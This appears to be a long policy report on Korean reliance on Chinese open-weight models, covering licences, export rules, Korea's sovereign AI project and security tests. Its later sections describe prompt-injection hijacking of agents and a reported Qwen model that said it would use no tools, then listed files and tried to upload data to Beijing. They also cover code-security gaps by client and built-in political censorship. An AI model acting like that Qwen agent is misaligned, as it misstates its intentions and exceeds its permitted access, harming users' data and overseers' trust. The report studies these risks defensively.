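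The bookshop's model has 8 billion parameters. The owner can move to the 9-billion Qwen3.5, but moving to the next generation after that would mean using a model three times as large, with 27 billion. At 4 bits per weight, that model takes up 13.5 gigabytes, so it still fits on a good gaming card, but it costs more to run and fine-tune. If Koreans choose Qwen for its range of small sizes, Alibaba could lose some of them without changing any licence. However, the small Qwen4 models could restore the old range within months.

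### Models that exclude South Korea

Some Chinese licences exclude Korean users altogether. Baidu released Ernie 5.5 Flash Base on 5 November under a licence that allows use only in permitted places, which do not include South Korea, the EU or the UK. According to 김, clause 5.3 bars people outside those permitted places from using, changing, distributing or displaying the model, its derivatives or its outputs.

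This restriction is unusually broad because it covers outputs. If a travel company in Tokyo used the model to write hotel descriptions and published them on its Korean website, it would apparently break the licence. A Korean developer could not avoid the restriction by starting from a Japanese fine-tune. Apache 2.0 has no comparable rule about a model's outputs.

Regional exclusions began before 2026. Tencent (2025) excluded South Korea, the EU and the UK from its licence for the image generator HunyuanImage 3.0 in September 2025. It did the same with the preview of its language model Hy3 in April 2026, then released the finished model under Apache 2.0 in July. Baidu also released Ernie 5.5 Flash Preview under Apache 2.0, weeks after the restricted Flash Base. In 2025 it had moved the other way, following an Apache-licensed Ernie 4.5 model with the closed Ernie 5.0, as VentureBeat (2025)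 reported.

So far the exclusions have had little effect on the models Koreans upload. Choi found only 26 new derivatives of Chinese models other than Qwen and DeepSeek, and the restricted Baidu and MiniMax models came out after his count ended. Students may also ignore the terms, though companies with lawyers and customers probably won't.

MiniMax has explained its exclusions in the most detail. On *Any License Question Ask here!*, a page about its H3 video model, the company cited unsettled rules on AI-generated video in South Korea, the EU and the UK, and, for the United States, a copyright dispute with Hollywood studios. MiniMax can filter API requests but cannot control how people use downloaded weights. It therefore offers the API worldwide and asks organisations in the excluded places to apply for a licence. The company described the restriction as "not yet" rather than "not ever".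 김 reported similar reasons for H3-Image.

Legal risk is a plausible explanation. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and includes duties to label AI-generated content. Baidu and Tencent left the United States off their lists of excluded places, which would be odd if they were retaliating against American allies. But MiniMax also has a commercial reason to prefer the API, because API customers pay by use. Legal risk alone also doesn't explain why Baidu treated two models of the same generation differently within a month.

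Kim Hyun-ju of the Korea AI and Software Industry Association told 김 that the main difficulty was predicting the terms, which a company may change between models within months or even weeks. She said it was hard to judge the motive for excluding Korea when companies had not explained it. She advised checking the licence of every version separately, even when the name stays the same. Qwen's GitHub page likewise refers users to the licence file supplied with each model's weights.

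That advice fits the evidence better than a general warning that China is closing its models. A company that checked only Tencent's April licence would have ruled out Hy3 unnecessarily. A company that assumed all Ernie models had the same licence terms could have built a product it had no right to sell.

### Export limits and American restrictions

Governments could cut off far more developers than any of these licences could. In July, *딥시크·키미 뜨자 美·中 동시에 빗장* (장, 2026) relayed foreign press reports that China's commerce ministry had discussed limits on foreign downloads of model weights with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. Under such limits, foreign customers would still have access to Chinese APIs. The ministry might add AI models to its list of technologies whose export is banned or requires permission, which already covers rare-earth processing and battery manufacturing.

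Chinese technology companies objected that this would make it harder to win developers and customers abroad. They had attracted users by giving away weights and then earned money from APIs and business services. On 18 October, two days after Choi's report came out, ZDNet Korea reported that China was pursuing limits on exports of core AI technology. Alibaba still published the Qwen4-35B-A3B weights in December, so a blanket ban on releasing weights abroad was evidently not in force.

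A ban on downloads would affect both the bookshop's developer and a large company. It would also push Korean users from self-hosting towards Chinese APIs, which raise the data concerns in Choi's survey. A Korean company that had avoided the API over those concerns would have to accept the risk, stay with an old model or change supplier.

The American measures under discussion in July targeted American companies. 장 described a proposal to bar companies that use Chinese models from government contracts, and another to put Chinese AI developers on a trade blacklist, so that American companies would need permission to use their models. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology advisory council, opposed such restrictions. He argued that two leading closed-model companies wanted the government to remove their open competitors.

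Both proposals could affect a Korean company's use of Qwen through its business partners, though neither would directly forbid it. An American contractor might require its Korean software supplier to avoid Chinese models. 今泉 gave Japanese companies a similar warning. A blacklist that covered Alibaba could also make Hugging Face, an American company, restrict or remove Qwen's pages. Korean developers could then download the weights from ModelScope, Alibaba's own platform, unless China restricted foreign downloads at the same time.

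### What a Korean company would keep and lose

According to 이, Choi's report warned that changed licences or an end to new releases could disrupt Korean developers. How badly a company would be affected depends on what it has already downloaded and how quickly its product needs to improve.

If Alibaba stopped releasing weights, a bookshop that hosts its own Qwen model under Apache 2.0 could keep running its customer chatbot. It could also go on fine-tuning, compressing and selling the model. Even if Alibaba deleted the original from Hugging Face, anyone with a copy could lawfully share it, and each recipient would have the same rights under the licence. A Chinese export rule might stop Alibaba from supplying more copies, but it would not revoke the licence on those already in Korea.

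The shop would lose future improvements, including any fixes for faults in the model. Apache 2.0 never entitled it to these, but regular releases have made them easy to take for granted. Over time, other developers would also stop updating their tools to support the old model.

How quickly an old model falls behind depends on the task. As a rough guide, in Alibaba's own tests, the score on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, rose from 21.6 for Qwen3.7-Max to 56.6 for Qwen3.8-Max. On LongBench v2, which tests understanding of long texts, it rose only from 65.3 to 66.3. A start-up that sells a coding assistant could lose customers within months if its competitors had the newer model. A bookshop whose chatbot answers questions about deliveries might not notice a difference for years, especially if it updates the documents the chatbot uses.

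A company that depends on an API is more exposed, because it has no copy of the model. If the model is under Apache 2.0, another provider can host it, and the company may need to change little more than an address and a password in its software. But Alibaba keeps the weights of Qwen4-Max, so no other provider can host that model without Alibaba's agreement.

A company could also switch to another model family, though it might lose some performance in Korean. In LG's own comparison, the largest open Qwen3.5 scored 77.4 on KMMLU-Pro, a test of Korean professional knowledge, and K-EXAONE 2.0 scored 69.1. On CLIcK, which covers Korean language and culture, they scored 88.9 and 84.2. These differences would matter for some products, but they do not suggest that a Korean company would be left without a usable model. K-EXAONE's size is the greater obstacle for a small business, which would more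 likely turn to Gemma or a smaller Korean model with a commercial licence.

Companies can reduce the risk cheaply in advance. The bookshop should keep its own copy of the original Qwen weights, their licence file and its fine-tuning data. A Korean start-up founded after a cut-off would have no saved copy, but it could still get an older Apache-licensed Qwen from anyone who had kept one.

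## Chinese models in Korean products, government systems and the sovereign AI project

Chinese models run in some Korean commercial services and in a platform for civil servants, but the public cases are too few to show how common this is. The government's main response is the sovereign AI project, which helps Korean companies train their own foundation models. The project has so far produced very large models, while the developers in Choi's count seem mostly to want small ones they can adapt.

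### Services with heavy traffic

The most direct account from a Korean company still comes from the official who told Moon that it mainly uses Qwen and DeepSeek for services with many users. Moon added that some Korean AI services already use Chinese models heavily, particularly where running costs matter. The official's wording suggests that the company follows the common practice of saving money by using a cheap model for the many routine requests and a more expensive one for the few hard ones. An online shop, for example, might send "Where is my parcel?" to DeepSeek and a disputed refund to GPT.

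A company that works this way could probably replace its Chinese model without losing much quality, because routine requests don't need the best model. But moving from DeepSeek's V4 Pro to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would make output about 34 times as expensive. The company would depend on its Chinese suppliers mainly for their low prices, so a cheap model from another country would remove most of that dependence. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna may already be cheap enough.

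Korean AI companies also see a market in replacing Chinese models. Lim Jung-hwan, chief executive of Motif Technologies, told Kim that his company wants its next model, Motif 4, to be a competitive substitute for Chinese models. Motif plans to release it in the first quarter of 2027. Lim presumably thinks some potential customers use Chinese models, but he did not say how many potential customers there are.

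### A Beijing institute's model in the government's platform

On 6 October, during parliament's annual audit of the science ministry, the opposition lawmaker Kim Jang-gyom pointed out that the government's shared AI platform, which supports civil servants' work across ministries, included a model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon acknowledged that public bodies and industry use Chinese models. He said the government would replace the platform's models with ones from the sovereign AI project, according to 김.

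김 did not name the BAAI model. Programmers know the institute best for BGE, a family of open-weight embedding models. If the platform uses one of these, it probably works as follows. A civil servant asks about the rules on parental leave, and the embedding model turns the question into a list of numbers, a. The platform has already made a similar list, b, for every passage in its documents. It compares a with each b, usually by cosine similarity:

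cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The platform passes the highest-scoring passages to a separate language model, which writes the answer. The Chinese model would influence which regulations the answer relied on, though it would not write any of the text the civil servant reads.

Such a model would send nothing to Beijing when run on the government's own machines. Replacing it would require the platform's operators to convert every stored document again, because lists of numbers made by different embedding models can't be compared. The sovereign AI project would also be an unusual source for a replacement, because its teams are building very large models that write text, and an embedding model has to be small and fast enough to run on every search. One of the teams could train a suitable model,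 but Bae would need to ask for it.

If the BAAI model writes text, replacing it is simpler in principle, though a much larger replacement would need more hardware. Either way, none of Choi's sources would have included the platform, because they did not cover the government's internal systems.

### The sovereign AI project and its originality rule

The science ministry launched the project in 2025 as an elimination contest. It lends the teams graphics cards, supplies data and drops teams after each evaluation until two remain. Government support has totaled about 200 billion won ($151 million), according to Moon. *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* (이, 2026) reported that the final target is at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's latest models from the preceding six months. The target rises as those models improve. If the best model scores 80 on a test, a team needs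 76, but if a rival reaches 90 before the evaluation, the team needs 85.5.

The project also required originality. Teams could use open-source software and published research, but the ministry's minimum condition was that they start with random weights, rather than weights copied from an existing model, and do the training themselves. A team could therefore use a Chinese model's design but not its trained weights.

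Five teams entered: LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI, the AI subsidiary of the games company NCSoft. They presented their first models in Seoul on 30 December 2025. Within days, developers who examined Naver Cloud's model found that its vision encoder, the part that reads images, had nearly the same weights as the one in Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The cosine similarity between the two sets of weights was above 0.99. It would be close to 0 for two encoders trained separately from random starting values.

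In January 2026 the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud for failing the originality rule and NC AI because of its overall score. Naver Cloud accepted the decision and did not compete for the extra place the ministry then opened, which went to Motif. The August evaluation eliminated Motif, leaving LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage.

The third round began in September and runs until the end of January. Nam (2026) reported in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* that the ministry would choose the two finalists by the end of 2026, but 이 gave mid-February 2027. February is more likely, because Bae was still referring to results in that month on 25 November.

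### What a vision encoder does

Suppose the bookshop in Daejeon wants its chatbot to accept photographs, so that a customer can send a picture of a damaged parcel. A language model can't read a photograph directly, so a vision encoder first cuts the picture into small squares. A photograph of 448 by 448 pixels yields 1,024 squares of 14 by 14 pixels. Each square has 588 numbers, one for each of three colours at each pixel.

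The encoder turns each square into a longer list of numbers, then adjusts each list based on the others, so that the list for a brown patch next to a torn edge can come to represent a ripped box. Qwen2.5's encoder combines neighbouring squares in groups of four, which leaves 256 lists. A small connecting network converts these to the form the language model uses for text tokens, and the model processes them together with the customer's question, much as it would process 256 extra tokens.

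Developers often reuse encoders because good ones are expensive to train and useful for many purposes. OpenAI trained CLIP, an influential encoder from 2021, on 400 million captioned pictures. It adjusted the weights so that the list of numbers for each picture became similar to the list for its own caption and unlike those for other captions. The resulting encoder works with almost any language model because an object looks the same whatever language is used to describe it. LLaVA, a widely copied vision model from 2023, combines CLIP's encoder with a language model derived from Llama. The same year, Alibaba built its first Qwen vision model using another group's published encoder, which it trained further.

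### Does reusing one count as dependence?

Naver Cloud replied that it had chosen a proven external encoder for compatibility with technology used worldwide and to make the whole system more efficient. It said the choice did not reflect a lack of ability, because it had its own encoder technology. It also said it had developed the core language model from scratch.

This defence has considerable merit. An encoder of this kind has several hundred million weights, a small part of a model with tens of billions. Naver Cloud had its own copy, which it could have kept using whatever Alibaba did. To change encoders, it would have had to retrain the connecting network and probably some of the language model's skill with images, but not start again.

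However, all the information the language model gets about a picture comes through the encoder. If the encoder blurs the difference between two similar Korean letters on a delivery label, the language model can't recover that difference. A company that uses someone else's encoder also takes on its faults, and gets less of the experience needed to correct them. The other teams also had a fair complaint if they had spent some of their limited computing time training encoders.

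The ministry set up the contest to find out whether Korean companies could train a whole model themselves. An entry with a borrowed part shows this less fully, even if the part is easy to replace, so eliminating Naver Cloud for using an Alibaba component was a reasonable way to enforce the rule. But the case is weak evidence that Naver depends on a Chinese supplier, at least if its account of having an alternative is accurate.

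The rule also differs greatly from Choi's definition of a Chinese-based model. Choi counted derivatives of language models, so a model that Naver Cloud had trained from scratch would not count as Chinese-based just because it used a Chinese encoder. But nearly all of the 1,845 derivatives would fail the ministry's rule. It would exclude a Korean student's version of Gemma or EXAONE as well as one of Qwen, because all of them start from weights that someone else trained.

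### Large models and developers with small machines

Choi said Korean open models need commercial licences, a range of sizes, and tools and examples for fine-tuning. The sovereign AI project has made some progress on licences, since LG released K-EXAONE 2.0 for unrestricted commercial use, although its standard terms for EXAONE 4.0 still forbid commercial use.

The sovereign AI project's second-round models have between 250 billion and 750 billion parameters (weights), according to Kim Hyun-ju of the Korea AI and Software Industry Association. She said small and medium-sized companies could find it hard to obtain and pay for the graphics cards to run them. Even the smallest is about 31 times the size of the bookshop's 8-billion-parameter model and would not fit on one 80-gigabyte card when compressed to 4 bits per weight.

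The models are large because of the project's target. A team that must reach 95 percent of the performance of the world's best models will build the largest model its hardware allows, and it gets no credit in that comparison for a good model that runs on a laptop. The project could meet all its goals and leave the 49.3 percent unchanged, because if each finalist published one enormous model that hardly anyone in Korea adapted, the developer in Daejeon would still start from Qwen.

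Small Korean models could change the count much faster. If a Korean company had offered good models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters under a permissive licence, and a quarter of this year's 864 Qwen derivatives had been built on them instead, the Korean share would have been 26.6 percent rather than 14.9. The Chinese share would have fallen to 37.6 percent, less than two points above the American share.

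The large models could help to produce such small ones. LG could train small models on answers written by K-EXAONE 2.0, as DeepSeek did with R1, and publish them. Anyone else in Korea with enough hardware to run K-EXAONE 2.0 could do the same, because the licence allows it. The developers Choi counted would benefit from the investment in very large models only if someone trained, published and maintained these small ones.

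The government's 2027 budget proposal included research on smaller, more efficient models and on AI that runs on phones and other devices, according to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. Nam reported that the sovereign AI project would shift its focus to particular industries and practical applications, and that each finalist could choose between that work and a new, more ambitious project. Kim wants public bodies and companies to have more chances to try the Korean models in real work and check how well they perform.

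The same budget proposal set aside 250 billion won for AI for Everyone, more than the support the sovereign AI project has received so far. Consortia led by Kakao, SK Telecom and KT are to offer chatbots and other assistants to the public, running on Korean models and with capacity for 10 million users a day. The service could greatly increase the use of Korean models, but it would compete mainly with ChatGPT and Gemini. It would therefore reduce Korea's use of American technology and not affect how many developers choose Qwen.

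### The 4.7 trillion won Frontier AI plan

The government proposed 4.7 trillion won ($3.48 billion) for the new project, called Frontier AI, more than 23 times the support Moon reported for the sovereign AI project. In July, Bae had said the project needed 3.5 trillion won, according to 헤럴드경제 미주판's *배경훈 부총리, “프론티어 AI 추진, 3조5000억원 대규모 투자 필요”* (2026).

The budget proposal that 서 described allows the later figure to be checked:

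| Item | Proposed for 2027 |
|---|---|
| 10,000 graphics cards of the class of Nvidia's Vera Rubin | 3.85 trillion won |
| About 1 trillion tokens of high-quality training data | 0.8 trillion won |
| Training specialists in generative AI | 0.025 trillion won |
| **Total** | **4.675 trillion won** |

The total rounds to 4.7 trillion. Some reports give 4.6 trillion, which is the figure truncated instead of rounded. The cards alone would be a large change in scale, because the sovereign AI project was to give each of its two finalists 1,000.

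The government would buy a stake in the work instead of giving a grant, so that the public could share in any returns, and companies would have to match its investment. The ministry's second vice-minister, Ryu Je-myung, said it was unrealistic to aim to match America's richest companies. He reportedly thought that about 5 trillion won of public money and a similar amount of private money could produce a model close to the best Chinese open models.

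Parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December, but that did not settle the amount for Frontier AI. The money was to come from a new Future Response Fund, whose planned spending lawmakers cut from 45.4 trillion to 39 trillion won, according to 조 (2026), in *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안…여야 '자평' 속 혁신당 '밀실 심사'*. A proportional cut would have left Frontier AI with about 4 trillion won. *미래대응기금 사업비 6.4조원 줄어…혼인·출산지원금 등 11개 이관* (이데일리, 2026) reports that much of the reduction came from moving 11 programmes, including a child allowance and grants for marriage and childbirth, to other parts of the budget, so Frontier AI may have lost less, or nothing. 조 gives no final figure for Frontier AI. The 4.7 trillion won is the government's request, which may not have been met in full.

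In October the ministry had also not decided how it would choose companies or whether it would set up a special company to hold the investment. The sovereign AI finalists would not enter automatically. The ministry planned to invite applications as soon as parliament approved the budget, about two months before it chose the finalists. An industry expert who had helped to judge the sovereign AI project told 이 that this order was bound to confuse the companies taking part.

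Opposition lawmakers objected to how the government had made the decision. Park Jeong-ha demanded records of the meetings behind such a large commitment. Bae answered that he had proposed the project himself and discussed it with the finance authorities and the president's office, but that it was still at the ideas stage and some minutes were not ready, according to 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의"*. Park also said the sovereign AI project had achieved too little for the publicity it received. Bae replied that it had strengthened Korea's position as the world's third AI power and that the third round aimed to come close to the open models in use worldwide, according to 서 and 안 (2026), in *[2026 국감] "'AI 대장동' 우려에…배경훈 부총리 "독파모 성과 내고 있다""*.

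Frontier AI is even less suited than the sovereign AI project to changing what Choi counted. The best Chinese open models have more than a trillion weights, and a Korean equivalent would probably be of similar size, which is far too large for the people who upload fine-tunes to work with. Such a model could matter more to services with heavy traffic. A company that now sends its requests to DeepSeek could send them to a Korean API without owning any graphics cards, if the price were similar. Ryu's target is for performance, however, and does not cover price.

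### Building Korean models or staying able to switch

An unnamed industry official told Lee that the greatest worry was dependence and a vulnerable supply chain, rather than leaked information. If the United States and China escalated their contest, sanctions or a sudden change of licence could seriously disrupt companies that had built services on one country's models. The official recommended a "two-track strategy", in which Korea develops its own secure models rather than simply relying more on foreign ones to save money in the short term.

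Liu Shaoshan, the Shenzhen researcher, told 李 and 唐 that choosing Chinese models was rational market behaviour for Korean developers. He said companies in any country risk lock-in if they rely too much on a single model, set of tools and service provider. Chinese experts whom 李 and 唐 consulted advised Korean companies to make their systems work with several models, keep a plan for switching between them, and review the security of data and models, instead of excluding suppliers by nationality. This advice is sound engineering practice and would protect a company equally well against dependence on an American supplier, though a Chinese state-run newspaper has an obvious interest in publishing it.

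The bookshop can check with little work that it can still switch from Qwen to Gemma. Once a year, its developer can set aside two hundred of the shop's questions and answers as a test, fine-tune Gemma on the rest, and see whether it does nearly as well as Qwen. A larger company has more to do, because its instructions, safety checks and connections to other software may all be tailored to one model. DoorDash estimated that replacing a single embedded model would take six months, which shows how much work can build up when a company doesn't prepare.

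Developers can switch models only if there is an alternative. If Alibaba stopped publishing small models, Korean developers would turn first to Google's, but Google could also change its policy. The argument for public spending on a Korean model is strongest here, because no bookshop can protect itself against several foreign companies closing their models at once. A Korean model would still not fully protect the shop if it were too large for the shop to run. In the meantime, developers could keep using the Qwen models they already have.

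Cost is the main argument against relying on domestic models alone. 李 and 唐 quoted Chey Tae-won, chair of SK Group, as saying earlier that Korea would find it hard either to lower the cost of AI or to surpass the United States in quality. Chey is not an opponent of Korean AI, since his group includes SK Telecom, one of the three teams left in the sovereign AI project. If he is right, a rule requiring companies to use Korean models would make them pay more for weaker products while their foreign competitors used whatever worked best.

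The two policies conflict less than they appear to in the political debate, because the government can fund Korean models without requiring anyone to use them, but they do compete for money and attention. A few billion won, a tiny fraction of the Frontier AI proposal, could pay for small models, Korean test sets and guides to moving from Qwen to another model family. The government's platform would be a sensible place to start. Bae has promised to replace its Chinese model with a Korean one, and the ministry could also require the platform's operators to show that they can replace any model in it, Korean or foreign.

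## Tests of security, data leakage and political bias

Companies in Choi's survey raised data leaks more often than any other concern. That fear is well founded for Chinese apps and APIs but mostly misplaced for a Qwen model that a company runs on its own machines. Even when run locally, Qwen censors answers about Chinese politics, at least in Chinese and English, and a derivative usually does the same unless its developer works to remove the behaviour. There is weaker evidence that Qwen writes less secure code for some clients. Nobody has publicly shown that Alibaba planted a hidden trigger in a released Qwen model.

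### Where a customer's message goes

If the Daejeon bookshop uses Alibaba's API, Alibaba receives the customer's question, and the contract and the law determine whether it may store the text, train on it or share it. Alibaba doesn't receive the question if the shop runs Qwen on its own servers. The shop could also rent Qwen from a Korean cloud company, which would then receive the text instead of Alibaba.

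Downloaded weights are only a file of numbers, so they can't send anything by themselves. Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote the worldwide count of derivatives, said that many companies still can't use Qwen or DeepSeek models because they come from China. Willison (2025) quoted him as saying that this applies to systems built by people who know that weights alone send no information to the model's developer.

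However, the program that runs the weights can send data. Developers increasingly run models as agents, where a program carries out commands the model writes, such as opening a file or fetching a web page. An agent with internet access can send out anything it can read. The bookshop's chatbot cannot do this because it only returns text to the customer.

### The DeepSeek app in Korea

DeepSeek launched its chatbot in Korea on 15 January 2025 and suspended it a month later, after the Personal Information Protection Commission, the country's privacy regulator, began asking questions. During that month DeepSeek sent user data to three companies in China and one in the United States without users' consent, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025).

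The data included users' full prompts, which went to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek replied that Volcano was legally separate from ByteDance and that the transfers helped to improve security and the app's interface. Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) reported that the regulator said those purposes didn't require entire prompts, and that DeepSeek stopped sending them on 10 April. DeepSeek had also trained its models on what people typed without letting them opt out, and had published its privacy policy only in Chinese and English.

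These findings concern consent and disclosure, not spying. Nam Seok, who led the investigation, said that services such as ChatGPT also transfer data abroad, but that DeepSeek had done so without telling users or asking their permission.

The regulator recommended that DeepSeek delete the transferred prompts, establish a legal basis for future transfers and publish a Korean privacy policy. Downloads resumed on 28 April with a Korean policy and a way to opt out. At the time, an official said the regulator had not yet verified that the prompts held by Volcano had been deleted, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025.

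Self-hosting would have prevented all of these transfers, because a company that ran DeepSeek's weights on a machine in Seoul would have sent nothing to Volcano.

### Hijacked agents

Outsiders can still make a self-hosted agent leak data. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, website or document that the agent will read. If the bookshop let its model read complaints and look up orders, a dishonest customer could use a complaint to instruct the model to send him other customers' addresses.

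In September 2025 CAISI published tests of three DeepSeek models, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). NIST, CAISI's parent agency, released a statement with the results in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used them to argue that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

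The DeepSeek result doesn't necessarily hold for Qwen, because each company trains its models separately, and Chinese models differ greatly on this kind of test. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) showed this with an open-weight model from a Beijing company. The testers built a simulated office with emails, a calendar and documents, gave the attacker four possible goals, and used the best of 31 public attacks against each model. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

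CAISI then used software to generate new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other Chinese open-weight models in the test, but fewer than the closed American ones. This result is especially credible because it doesn't support Lutnick's argument. CAISI also ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, as a self-hosting company would. But neither evaluation included Gemma or Llama, so a Korean developer can't learn from them whether switching from Qwen to an American open-weight model would make an agent safer.

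### The upload command in Cohere's test

On 26 October 2026 Cohere, a Canadian AI company that competes with Alibaba, reported an incident that challenges the idea that self-hosting keeps data safe. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* describes a test in which Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, running as an agent on a Microsoft security benchmark, had to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools, but then produced commands that listed files, checked which transfer programs the machine had, and tried to upload a short test string to Alibaba Cloud storage in Beijing.

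The upload failed because Cohere had cut the test machine off from the internet. Constantin (2026) reported in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* that such behaviour occurred in fewer than one call in 100,000, and that running the same prompt again produced a normal answer.

Cohere looked for the cause by giving the model the beginning of its own command and sampling hundreds of continuations. Between 23 and 36 percent of them contacted an internal address from which cloud machines fetch temporary access keys. When Cohere added the option that saves a download to disk, the share of continuations that contacted hosts on its watchlist rose from 0.5 to 23 percent. The most common of these hosts was an Alibaba file service. These percentages measure what the model tends to write after an unusual opening, not how often it would write that opening unprompted.

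Cohere said it couldn't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. Researchers consulted by TechCrunch thought a training quirk more likely, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026). For example, Alibaba may have trained the model on its own cloud, where commands that move files to Beijing would be routine. A test string is worthless to a spy, but a spy could sensibly start by checking that uploads work. Alibaba had not commented by 27 October, according to Cornelißen's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026).

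The incident concerns one model, which Alibaba released on 24 August, a week before Choi's count ended, so hardly any of the 864 Korean Qwen derivatives can descend from it. But it shows that a short test can easily miss rare behaviour. At a rate of one upload attempt per 100,000 calls, a company that tried 1,000 calls before launch would have about a 1 percent chance of seeing one. With 10,000 calls a day after launch, it could expect one every ten days. Blocking outgoing connections, as Cohere did, stops the upload even if nobody has noticed the behaviour.

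### Unsafe code

Self-hosting a model does not protect against bad code, because a programmer may copy a flaw from the model's answer into a product. Hirundo, a company that evaluates and modifies open-weight models for customers, tested whether Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct writes worse code for some clients than for others. It repeatedly asked the model for the same web service, with registration, login and storage for private text, and changed only the sentence naming the client. It then ran ready-made attacks against each program and called the program exploitable if at least one attack worked.

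*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) gives these results:

| Flaw | Client with worse code | Client with better code |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitable program | US defence contractor: 70% | Chinese defence contractor: 59% |
| Any logged-in user could read everyone's private data | Hong Kong pro-democracy group: nearly half | Neutral client: about a third |
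| Exploitable program, despite instructions to write secure code | US defence contractor: 74% | Neutral client: 59% |

Hirundo calculated that each of these gaps was unlikely to be due to chance. However, it tested only one model on one task, chosen from 11 because it had shown the clearest gap. The gaps could be much smaller with other models or tasks. By 1 November nobody outside the company appeared to have repeated the study. Hirundo also promotes a modified version of the model as the remedy.

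Hirundo also said the study couldn't show whether anyone had created the gaps on purpose. A model could learn to associate certain clients with bad code from its training text. None of the four clients was Korean, so the study doesn't show whether a model would treat a Korean defence company like the American contractor or the neutral client. Such a company could repeat the test with its own name, or leave its name out of the instructions.

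All clients share a risk that is larger than the differences between them, and American models share it too. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested several American models on 50 programming prompts. The open-weight Llama 3.3 70B produced vulnerable code for 68 percent of the prompts, and GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so for 60 to 66 percent. Explicit security instructions lowered the average for the five models tested by only 4 percentage points, and Llama's rate rose by 2. These tests differ too much from Hirundo's to support a ranking of Qwen against Llama.

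*WildCode Revisited* (2025) gave the same 1,126 requests to Qwen3-30B and to gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight family. Qwen refused the fewest requests of all the models in the study, but that does not show whether the code it wrote was less secure.

### Political censorship

The evidence for censorship is much stronger, because several groups have found it with different methods. In a study published in PNAS Nexus in February 2026, researchers put 145 political questions to models from China and elsewhere. The Chinese models refused more questions and gave shorter, less accurate answers. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but language mattered less than whether a model came from China.

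In October, Interpretic AI, which publishes modified models, put those questions to Qwen3.8-27B, only in Chinese. This is one of the newest Qwen models that a Korean developer could run on a single card. Interpretic used another language model to grade the answers, and it classified 98 of the 113 answers to politically sensitive questions (86.7 percent) as censored. Interpretic did not name the grading model or say whether a person had checked its classifications, so the exact figure is less reliable than the general finding that Qwen censored most of these answers.

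CAISI uses a slightly different measure, the share of Chinese Communist Party talking points that a model's answers agree with. In late 2025 it found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent in Chinese, but only 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI called DeepSeek's R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model it had tested, and Kimi was about as censored in Chinese. Qwen3-Next-80B was in the same comparison and was presumably less censored, so the figures for Kimi and DeepSeek shouldn't be applied to it. The only American model in the comparison was the closed GPT-5.

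Chinese law is a likely reason for the censorship. Since August 2023, providers of AI services to the public in mainland China have had to prevent content such as incitement to subvert state power. The rules exempt models that don't serve that public, but a company that trains one model for customers at home and abroad may well leave the same restrictions in the weights it gives away.

None of these results is for Korean. Kimi's low scores in Spanish and Arabic suggest that censorship could be weaker in Korean than in Chinese, but Korea also has its own disputes with China, such as whether the ancient kingdom of Goguryeo belongs to Korean or Chinese history. CEPA, an American think tank, described three European assessments that found content controls extending well beyond China's domestic politics. In one, Estonia's foreign intelligence service reported that DeepSeek left out key information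 about Estonian security and inserted Chinese propaganda. Testing Qwen in Korean on topics like these would be cheap, and much more useful to Korean companies than another test in Chinese.

Censorship matters little to a shop that answers questions about deliveries, but a great deal to a newspaper, a school or the government's platform for civil servants, where a reader might not notice that a summary left something out.

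### What a derivative inherits

A derivative starts with all of its base model's weights, and so by default with all of its knowledge, habits and faults. Fine-tuning changes the weights only in ways that reduce the error on the developer's examples. The bookshop's five thousand answers about deliveries and returns include nothing about Tiananmen Square, so they don't train the model to answer questions about it differently. Making a compressed copy involves no new examples, and the copy will usually behave much like the original.

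*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) supports this reasoning with an experiment on Qwen2.5. Alibaba published both a base version, which had only learned to predict text, and an "instruct" version, which it had trained further to answer users. Researchers trained the base version to match the instruct version's internal calculations on harmless prompts. The two then behaved alike on other subjects too, but still differed greatly on politically sensitive questions about China. The same procedure with two versions of Meta's Llama 2 produced no such gap.

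The result suggests that Alibaba added much of this sensitivity in later training, and that training on harmless text transfers little of it. A developer who starts from a base version may therefore inherit less censorship than one who starts from an instruct version. The researchers made no claim about Alibaba's intent.

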